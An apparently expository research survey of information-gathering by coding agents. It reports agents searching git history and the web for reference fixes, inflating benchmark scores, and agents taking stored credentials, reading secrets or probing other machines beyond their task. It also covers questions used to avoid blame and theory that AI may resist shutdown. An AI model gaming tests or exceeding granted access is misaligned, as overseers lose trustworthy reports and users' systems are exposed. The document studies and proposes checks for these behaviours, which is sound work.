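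An agent that asks more questions isn't necessarily seeking more information, because some questions mainly give the user a chance to let it stop. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a case study of Claude Code optimizing low-level GPU programs, 24 of the agent's 35 structured questions included an option to accept the current state or stop.

A researcher can test whether an agent's questions serve to gather information by replaying attempts from just after a question, each time with a different plausible reply. If the agent's next edits are the same whatever the user says, the agent didn't use the reply. The researcher can also compare how often the agent asks questions on clear but difficult tasks and on ambiguous but easy ones. An agent that asks to resolve uncertainty about the request should ask more on the ambiguous tasks, while one that asks to avoid blame will ask more on the difficult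 ones.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest published dataset on questions from a deployed coding agent, covering 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is everything the agent does between a user message and the next time it stops.

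Anthropic takes Claude's more frequent questions on harder tasks as a sign that it has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Complex tasks may also have longer turns, which would give Claude more chances to run into something it needs to ask about. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so these rates may not apply to other companies' models.

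Many of Claude's stops had little to do with unclear requests. In a sample of turns where it stopped, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 21% were to get diagnostic information or test results. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 12% were to ask for credentials, and 11% were to ask for approval.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found that Claude Code asked for clarification much less often, in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. The two studies cover different users and periods and may define a clarifying question differently, so the gap doesn't show that Claude began to ask less.

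Users in the same dataset interrupted Claude Code or objected to its work after about half of their prompts. Asking a question first would have prevented only some of these objections. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 16,118 cases in which developers corrected or objected to what an agent had done. A language model attributed 15% of the cases to an underspecified instruction, including one in which an agent built infinite scrolling for a developer who wanted page navigation. It attributed 36% to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. The model agreed with human experts 72% of the time, so these percentages are approximate. In some sessions, agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to.

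## Searches for answers and access outside the task

An agent can go beyond its task by reading more of the permitted material than the work requires, such as eight project files when three would do. It can also look somewhere the task's author did not intend, for example by searching for the project's own fix, which is out of bounds even if the agent opens only one item. Several developers have caught agents looking for answers this way, and some agents have also used credentials or private material that their task did not call for.

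### Fixes left in the environment

To build a training task from a real bug, trainers usually copy the project and reset it to the commit (saved version) just before the fix. Git, the program that stores these versions, keeps the later ones until someone removes them, so the fix can still be on the disk.

*LEGO-RL* reports that before defences were added, agents read the git history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. It doesn't explain what the range covers. The range could reflect different harnesses, task collections or stages of development, so neither end is a reliable rate for a typical agent. It also doesn't separate agents looking for the fix from agents reading old commits to understand the code. The 1.9% is clearer evidence that agents were looking for answers, since they have little other reason to download the reference fix.

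The developers then reduced each project's history to a single commit while the agent worked, and put the network behind a firewall that the agent couldn't change. Song and colleagues instead disabled `git log` and `git show`, which display past commits. This is less thorough because other git commands can read the same data.

Traces of an answer can remain after the history is removed. In early training and testing for *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains one model on several kinds of task, agents also copied working code from build output and from duplicate source folders.

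Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more elaborate cases. For some training tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, and Composer has to rebuild it. In one task, Composer found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out the file's format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring but doesn't report how common they were.

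### Why outcome-only reward favours answer-hunting

The fix is usually the most valuable information an agent could find. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a bug, and any search lowers the reward by 0.01. Reading one more project file would raise its chance to 35%, so the net value of reading it is 0.04. Searching the history has a 20% chance of turning up the fix, which guarantees success. The net value of that search is

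$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.30 - 0.30 - 0.01 = 0.13$$

or about three times as much. If the agent already had a 95% chance of solving the bug, the net value would be zero.

A pass-or-fail reward gives a copied fix the same score as an original one. If two of eight attempts copy the fix and pass, and only one of the other six passes, the two that copied each get an advantage of +1.29, while the other six average −0.43. Training then reinforces the search for the fix, along with everything else in those two attempts.

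Something like this may have happened at Poolside, which trains its own coding models. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the SWE-Bench Pro score of its Laguna M.1 model jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, during one reinforcement learning run. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, and the team found that the agent was finding fixes in the git history. After the team removed the later commits, it found agents looking for solutions on GitHub, in web archives and in package registries. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model did this before training, so the jump suggests that training increased the behavior but doesn't measure by how much.

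### How often agents look for the answer

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested three open models on two coding benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. They used either an ordinary prompt, which neither allowed nor forbade looking up solutions, or the same prompt with a rule against it. Three language models judged each attempt. These are the results with network access:

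| Benchmark and model | Attempted a shortcut, ordinary prompt | Attempted a shortcut, rule stated | Solved, ordinary prompt | Solved, rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% | 14.2% | 80.6% | 73.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% | 9.8% | 87.7% | 75.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% | 13.8% | 89.6% | 76.9% |
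| DeepSWE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.1% | 8.0% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| DeepSWE, GLM-5.3-Flash | 55.5% | 2.9% | 65.5% | 59.9% |
| DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 74.6% | 4.7% | 62.2% | 59.9% |

Turning off the network barely changed how often the agents tried, but stating the rule in the prompt cut attempts by more than three-quarters in every row. Many of the agents had therefore tried something no one had told them not to do.

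The rates also overstate how much the agents searched, because Ludwig and colleagues also count code that a model reconstructs from memory. With the network off and later commits removed, the judges still found successful shortcuts in 24% to 34% of attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual. The models probably recalled the answers in most of these attempts, since the environment no longer contained them.

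Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a Cursor audit of 731 SWE-Bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. It found the fix on the public web in 57% of attempts and in the git history in 9%. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted the network, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

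Those figures imply that the agent often looked up answers it didn't need. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 under the restrictions. If the restrictions affected only the tasks with retrieved fixes, the agent could have solved about three-quarters of those tasks by itself.

Composer 2.5 fell further in the same test, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) made a similar comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual by removing only the later commits. None of the eight models scored higher afterward, and Opus 4.7 dropped the most, by 8.0 points.

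Agents also look for answers when none are available. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested nine models on 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects, without network access or later commits. Nearly every model searched for the fix or the hidden tests on some tasks, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut from training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but Gui did not test versions of the models from before reinforcement learning, and the models could also have learned how benchmarks work from ordinary text. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at an old commit and that the fix might still be present.

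Opus 4.8 was the exception, flagged only for checking installed packages on a task about a build failure, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Jain's audit found many cases of it in Opus 4.8. The settings differed considerably, since Gui's agents could only read files and had no network, while most of the lookups in Jain's audit went through the web. Jain also found more attempts when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

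### Evidence about what the agents want

These searches are good evidence that agents look for whatever will earn the reward, but weak evidence that they value information for its own sake. An agent that did would also read things that couldn't affect its score, and these searches are narrow. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues ways that coding agents exploit their rewards, gives the example of an agent searching a project's history for the number of the change connected to the fix.

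Gui's agents kept searching for the fix or the tests even where nothing had leaked. This may not reflect a general habit of searching, because an agent that has often found leaked answers has reason to keep checking for them. Showing a broader habit would require tasks on which the extra information can't help.

### Credentials and private material

Agents have also sought access their users hadn't given them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data pipeline running. When a job couldn't read its files, the agent searched for stored credentials and moved some to another machine without permission. OpenAI found that the model took seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. It suspects the model's greater persistence is part of the reason, and says such behaviour generally involves treating anything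 not explicitly prohibited as allowed.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). These cover many kinds of misconduct, including deleting data. Flags for credential searches, counted across severity levels, were more frequent with Astra, even though flags fell overall. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a service's secret key and read messages with it.

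These rates are low partly because agents meet no obstacle in most tasks. OpenAI also ran tests that begin just after the agent has met a barrier, such as being denied access. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Rates from ordinary work are therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do when its task is blocked.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks. Among other things, the model had tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from an evaluation server. Like the searches for fixes, this was an attempt to find the answer.

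Another case fits that explanation less well. During a test of new safeguards, the model noticed that a resource was missing, then explored other machines belonging to its user and tried to reach some belonging to other employees. OpenAI writes that the model had no good reason to do so. The model may have been looking for the missing resource, and a single low-severity case can't show a general interest in other people's machines.

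The most serious reports come from cybersecurity tests, where models are assigned to break into systems. After its models compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI found a few other cases of models using publicly exposed credentials, including four accounts on four services. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete their evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 4.6, in a misconfigured exercise, entered an outside system it believed was in scope and read one person's private information. In a review of such incidents, Anthropic names recklessness "in the narrow pursuit of a task" as a recurring problem.

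Clear limits help here too. The UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra acted outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Companies choose which incidents to describe, so an overall rate can't be calculated from the published cases. But in nearly all of them, the agent used the access to finish its task.

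### How to check for out-of-bounds searches

A researcher can look for this behaviour in five steps:

1. **List what the task permits.** The list should cover commits, folders, websites and credentials. Ludwig and colleagues allow the starting commit and everything before it. The agent's prompt should state the same limits.
2. **Flag every read outside the list**, including failed ones. A blocked search returns nothing but still shows what the agent was looking for.
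3. **Classify each flagged read** by what the agent was trying to learn and what it did next.
4. **Count attempts, successful retrievals and solved tasks separately.** Sealing the environment can prevent retrieval without changing how often the agent tries.
5. **Rerun the tasks in a sealed environment** to see how much of the score depended on retrieved answers.

The third step needs the most judgment:

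| Class | What the log shows | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accident | A routine command returns forbidden material, and the agent doesn't pursue it | A list of commits includes one from after the starting point |
| Ordinary exploration | The agent is trying to understand the current code or environment | It checks which packages are installed to fix a build failure |
| Answer-hunting | The agent looks for the fix, the hidden tests or someone else's solution | It searches for the change that fixed the bug, then opens it |

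An agent that comes across a later commit by accident is searching for answers if it notices that the commit contains the fix and opens it to copy that fix. Some cases are unclear. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a program for rendering images and found a similar program on its author's website. The agent used that program as inspiration without copying it, as a human programmer might.

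Language-model judges can do most of the sorting, but a person should check the attempts they flag, especially when answer-hunting is rare. If agents hunt for answers in 5% of attempts, and a judge flags all of those plus 10% of the rest, about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. Ludwig and colleagues' judges agreed with people on 87.8% of attempts overall.

Deleting the whole commit history is the simplest safeguard, but it removes legitimate information. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) calls for research on training agents to find relevant commits and check old explanations against the current code. An agent can't learn that from a project with a single commit. Deleting only the commits after the starting point removes the fix and keeps the useful history.

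Comparisons of how agents read before and after training should separate out the attempts in which the agent looked for the answer and found it. An agent that copies a leaked fix may pass every test after opening only one or two files, which can make it seem that training taught the agent to read efficiently.

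## Testing whether information gathering has become a general habit

Training an agent on one kind of task can change how it gathers information on another. One agent took more turns on search questions after reinforcement learning on software bugs alone, and another, trained on office work, reread less in software projects. Neither result shows that an agent gathers information even when it doesn't help. To show that, a researcher has to give the agent tasks where the information has no value and compare its behaviour with that of the same model before training.

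### Why most goals favour information

The argument that very different agents would pursue some of the same intermediate goals goes back to Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that a system will have unless its designers counteract them. He argued that even a chess-playing robot would have reason to resist being switched off and to acquire resources, because both would help it play better chess.

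Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) argues that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Gathering knowledge is part of improving one's thinking, but Bostrom adds that an agent may prefer to have less knowledge if acquiring it takes time and effort.

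In the calendar bug example from earlier, an agent has a reason to open `parser.py` whether its goal is to repair the date parser, replace it or sabotage it. It doesn't have to value reading the file for its own sake.

In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what rational agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. Gallow finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's desires, and toward choices that leave more options later, but not toward the other items on Bostrom's list. Learning before acting may fit the biases toward leaving less to chance and leaving more options, since it lets an agent match its later choices to the facts. Still, we can't predict from a bias averaged over random desires how much a particular agent will read for a particular task.

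An agent that gathers information only as a means to its goal should stop when more information can no longer improve its choice. If it keeps reading past that point, that is evidence that it isn't reasoning this way, or at least that it does so badly.

### How a habit could spread without a plan

Training could reinforce a routine, such as searching the project whenever a new task arrives, without the agent ever reasoning about the value of information. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models by the computations that influence their actions and that particular contexts can activate. A routine like this needs no goal of its own, and it may activate on a task where searching is useless.

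How fast it spreads depends partly on how common it was to begin with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics to predict how behaviours change under group-relative training. In one batch, the logarithm of a behaviour's weight grows by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar{A}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is their average advantage and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe.

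Suppose attempts that read the tests first score half a standard deviation above the others. Advantages in a group average zero, so if a share $\pi$ of attempts read the tests first, their mean advantage $\bar{A}$ is $0.5(1-\pi)$, and the habit's growth is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$. The habit grows about five times as fast when half of the attempts show it as when 5% do, and slows once nearly all do. The Beam team found that the starting rate and the reward advantage together predicted changes in alignment-related behaviour better than the starting rate alone.

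Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how training can strengthen a model's existing tendencies, with the strongest gaining the most. If an agent reads widely after reinforcement learning, much of that habit may therefore come from its pretraining or from the demonstrations it imitated.

The strongest objection is that reading before acting is just competence. A good programmer opens the relevant file before editing it in every project, and no one infers a drive to acquire information from that. One reader of *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reasoning patterns spread in training, makes a similar point about arithmetic, which probably generalises well too.

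This reply works whenever reading helps the agent succeed, but it doesn't cover an agent that keeps reading when nothing it finds could change its next action. The searches for leaked fixes described earlier are not an example of such reading.

### What varied training should favour

*Physics of RL* also contains a toy model of why some patterns spread across tasks. It divides attempts into those that use a general strategy and those that rely on skills specific to one environment (one kind of task). The expected reward in an environment is

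$$R = p\,s_{\text{general}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{local}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model uses the general strategy, and each $s$ is the average reward for attempts of that type. Training changes all three quantities, and what the model learns in one environment can carry over to others.

Suppose a trainer can run 1,000 updates. Suppose also that an update that strengthens a general habit in one environment has a tenth of that effect in every other environment, while an update to a local skill has no effect elsewhere. With a single environment, both get the full benefit of 1,000 updates. If the trainer spreads the updates evenly over 100 environments, each local skill gets 10. In each environment, the habit gets 10 directly and the equivalent of 99 more from the other 990, which is about 11 times as much training as the local skill gets.

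In the toy model, a strategy that is rare at the start can still become dominant if the training is varied enough, and the rarer it is, the more environments it takes. The essay's main example is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to get a high reward and acts accordingly. According to the essay, the same analysis could apply to other patterns that help on enough of the training. The toy model relies on strong assumptions, such as that every attempt either uses the strategy or doesn't, and that the effects of different environments add up.

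*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) develops a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. The paper's example is again reward-seeking, and it focuses mainly on misaligned traits. Extending the prediction to reading and searching is reasonable, but researchers would still have to measure whether those habits spread in the same way.

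The effect may be weaker for reading. A capable model that correctly infers what earns reward can usually benefit from that knowledge, whereas reading uses up context and can distract the agent. Varied training tasks can also discourage a fixed habit of reading, because if some of them punish unnecessary reading, the best overall strategy is to read only when it helps.

The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from one training run, sided more with what they expected their grader to reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed. Varied training also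 doesn't always make agents do more. The agent that Mehta and colleagues trained on 1,700 coding tasks took fewer steps afterward.

### From software bugs to search questions

Cao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that longer attempts can carry over to a new kind of task. They trained Qwen3-32B only on software bugs, then tested it on three other benchmarks. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and a fixed collection of documents, including some that support the answers and some that are misleading. Terminal-Bench has 80 command-line tasks, and WebArena has 812 tasks on working websites.

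| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average turns, BrowseComp-Plus | 3.68 | 4.6 |
| Correct answers, BrowseComp-Plus | 18.1% | 19.4% |
| Tasks solved, Terminal-Bench | 13.75% | 16.25% |
| Tasks solved, WebArena | 15.8% | 17.0% |

The trained model took 25% more turns on BrowseComp-Plus, and Cao and colleagues report that it also made more search calls. With 830 questions, an increase of almost one turn per question is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were sampled. The gain in accuracy, about 11 more correct answers, is much less certain. The standard error of the difference is about 1.9 percentage points if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

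The trained model took roughly 760 more turns in total, or about 70 for each additional correct answer. This looks like a habit that spread beyond where it was useful. But some of those turns may have been sensible attempts at questions the model still couldn't answer, and Cao and colleagues don't report how many searches repeated earlier ones.

The training setup could have lengthened attempts without creating a habit of gathering information. It included the search hints and the exclusion of cut-off attempts described earlier, and the harness also gave the model hints when a tool call failed or an edit needed to be checked again.

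The model may have learned to persist. Cao and colleagues note that agents built on general-purpose models often give up early or fail to call tools properly. Training that fixes those problems would add turns on almost any task. A second training run without the hints would show how much the hints mattered. To separate searching from persistence, the researchers could train another copy of the model on long tasks that require many actions but little searching, then compare both copies on BrowseComp-Plus.

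Training an agent on some tasks doesn't always improve its performance on similar ones. In a smaller experiment, the same team trained Qwen3-8B to operate a computer. Its reward on the 32 training tasks rose steadily, but its accuracy on validation tasks hardly improved.

### From office work to software projects

Surge AI, the training-data company behind Mehta and colleagues' run, also trained an agent, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and similar work (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*). None of the tasks involved software engineering. After training, the model solved 26.3% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, up from 20.5%.

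Ritchie and colleagues call one of the abilities they studied "state construction". It means gathering information about the environment, interpreting it, combining it and keeping it available for later decisions. They compared the original and trained models on 731 software tasks:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval calls per attempt | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Distinct pieces of retrieved text | 7,985 | 9,019 |
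| Retrieved text already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Position of the first test, as a share of the attempt | 70.8% | 62.0% |

A "piece" is a run of 12 tokens, and retrieval calls are read-only commands. Applying the average repeated share to the average amount of distinct text gives similar totals for the two models, about 10,300 pieces retrieved before training and 10,500 after. The trained model retrieved more distinct text with slightly fewer calls.

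This fits better with an agent that keeps track of what it has already seen than with a general habit of reading more. However, the retrieval count leaves out test runs, which also provide information, and the share of attempts with at least one formal test nearly doubled. The agent may have shifted some effort from reading code to running it.

Individual cases suggest that using information well mattered as much as finding it. In one task, the agent had to make Ansible, an automation tool, reject reserved Python words as names. The original model read the relevant imports but called a function in a way those imports didn't allow, and 19 tests failed. When its own check exposed the error, it changed the check's setup instead of fixing the faulty code. The trained model found the project's central validator and reused it.

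In a market-research task, both models found spreadsheet cells that contained formulas. The original model discarded them as non-numeric. The trained model reopened the workbook to get the calculated values, which it needed for its report.

Ritchie and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to find where such pairs diverged and checked its reports by hand. They examined only tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed, including 77 from SWE-Bench Pro. Judging by the overall scores, the trained model failed about 35 other tasks that the original passed. The overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 77 cases can't show how often the trained model's new behaviour helped or hurt.

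The largest uncertainty is which part of the training changed the behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. It may have copied Kimi's way of reading and testing, and the published comparison doesn't include the model as it was after imitation but before reinforcement learning. Ritchie and colleagues also trained only one model once, and didn't compare training on office tasks with the same amount of training on software tasks. They acknowledge that general changes in exploration, persistence, instruction following or tool use could explain part of the gain.

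Both studies show that training in one domain can affect information gathering in another, but they don't show the same habit spreading. Cao and colleagues' agent took more turns, while Ritchie and colleagues' agent made slightly fewer retrieval calls and repeated itself less.

### Five tests

An agent with a flexible skill gathers information when it predicts that the information will help, while an agent with a fixed habit does so because tasks usually start that way. The two can behave identically on ordinary tasks, so the tests below vary how useful the information is.

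| Change to the task | A flexible skill predicts | A fixed habit predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply all the needed context in the prompt | The agent reads little or nothing more | It reads about as much as usual |
| Make further reading useless | It stops once it can tell that reading won't help | It keeps reading |
| Raise the cost of reading | It drops the least useful reads first | It reads about as much at every price |
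| Change the goal | It reads what the new goal requires | It opens the same files in the same order |
| Block one source | It finds a permitted substitute if the information is worth the effort | It repeats the blocked call or carries on without the information |

Neither transfer study included all of these tests, though Cao and colleagues ran part of the last one. Some earlier experiments are also close to individual tests in the set.

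**Supplying the context** is the easiest test to start with. The researcher chooses a project small enough to fit in the prompt, includes every file, and leaves the reading tools available. Any further read can then return only text the agent already has. Both the original and the trained model should attempt the tasks with and without the supplied files. Suppose these are the average numbers of files read:

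| Model | Files not supplied | Files supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 4 | 1 |
| After training, flexible skill | 8 | 1 |
| After training, fixed habit | 8 | 5 |

When they have to find the information themselves, both trained agents read four more files than they did before training. When the files are supplied, the agent with the flexible skill reads no more than before, while the agent with the fixed habit still reads four more. If the change varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 4 files, about 125 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting an average increase of one file. Test runs need to be counted separately, because they can provide new information even when the agent has every file.

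Wu, Kuang and colleagues' search model took far fewer turns when it received supporting evidence, as one would expect if its information gathering were a flexible skill. But the test didn't compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how training affects this flexibility.

A test for useless reading needs a task where the agent can tell that more reading won't help, because otherwise it has good reason to continue. In a simple version, the prompt tells the agent to create a new file and gives its exact contents. The agent might sensibly check whether a file with that name already exists, but nothing else in the project could change what it should write. In a harder version, the search tool returns only irrelevant documents, and the researcher counts how many searches the agent makes before it stops.

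Tang, Yang and colleagues' outcome-trained search agents searched even when they could have answered from memory, as they would if searching were a fixed habit. But the agents may have searched because they couldn't distinguish their reliable memories from their unreliable ones. A better test would use questions that the model answers correctly every time and with high confidence, or put the answer in the prompt.

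**Penalizing reads** works best with several penalty sizes, which show whether the agent gives up the right reads. Suppose one read would increase the agent's chance of success by 20 points and another by 3. If each read carries a penalty of 0.01 of a solved task, the agent should make both. At 0.05 it should make only the first, and at 0.25 neither. Testing only a high penalty could mislead the researcher, because an agent might stop reading altogether whenever a prompt mentions a penalty.

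This test differs from experiments in which trainers penalized agents for searching. Those penalties changed the agent during training, whereas this test uses a finished agent and states a new penalty in the prompt. The harness should also enforce the penalty, for example by deducting each read from a visible budget.

**Changing the goal** while keeping the same project tests whether the agent chooses what to read based on the goal. In the calendar program, one request could be to fix the leap-year bug and another to translate the labels on a form. The researcher checks how many of the same files the agent opens for both requests, then compares this overlap with the overlap between two attempts at the same request. Some overlap is normal, since any agent has to learn how the project is organized. If the overlap is as high for different requests as for repeated ones, the agent is probably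 following a routine.

Brown and Young (2026) offer a useful model for this test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, although they studied goals rather than reading. They compared more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features drove how the agents generalised. A coding agent might similarly learn to look for information when it sees a conspicuous cue, such as a folder of tests, rather than when it needs to. The test should therefore vary such cues separately from the goal.

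Cao and colleagues partly ran the test of **blocking a source** by removing the special search tool after training. The agent performed about as well with only a shell and a file editor, which they describe as internalised search behaviour. The result shows that the agent didn't depend on that one tool, but they don't report how often it searched through the shell, and they didn't compare tasks on which searching was more or less useful.

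A fuller version of the test would block a source the agent needs in half of the tasks and a source it doesn't need in the other half. If information gathering is a flexible skill, the agent should look for a substitute only in the first half. If it also looks for substitutes in the second half, it has learned something broader than a fixed routine, because it is taking new steps to get information it can't use. The prompt should list the permitted sources so that evaluators can tell resourcefulness from ignoring a restriction.

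These tests could also show whether varied training creates the habit. A researcher could train several copies of a small model with the same compute, some on one kind of task and others on many. Half of each group would also train on tasks where unnecessary reading lowers the reward. If variety alone produces a fixed habit, the copies with varied training should read the most when the prompt already contains everything they need. If the habit forms because useless reads are never penalized, the copies that were penalized for them should read less, however varied the rest of their training was.
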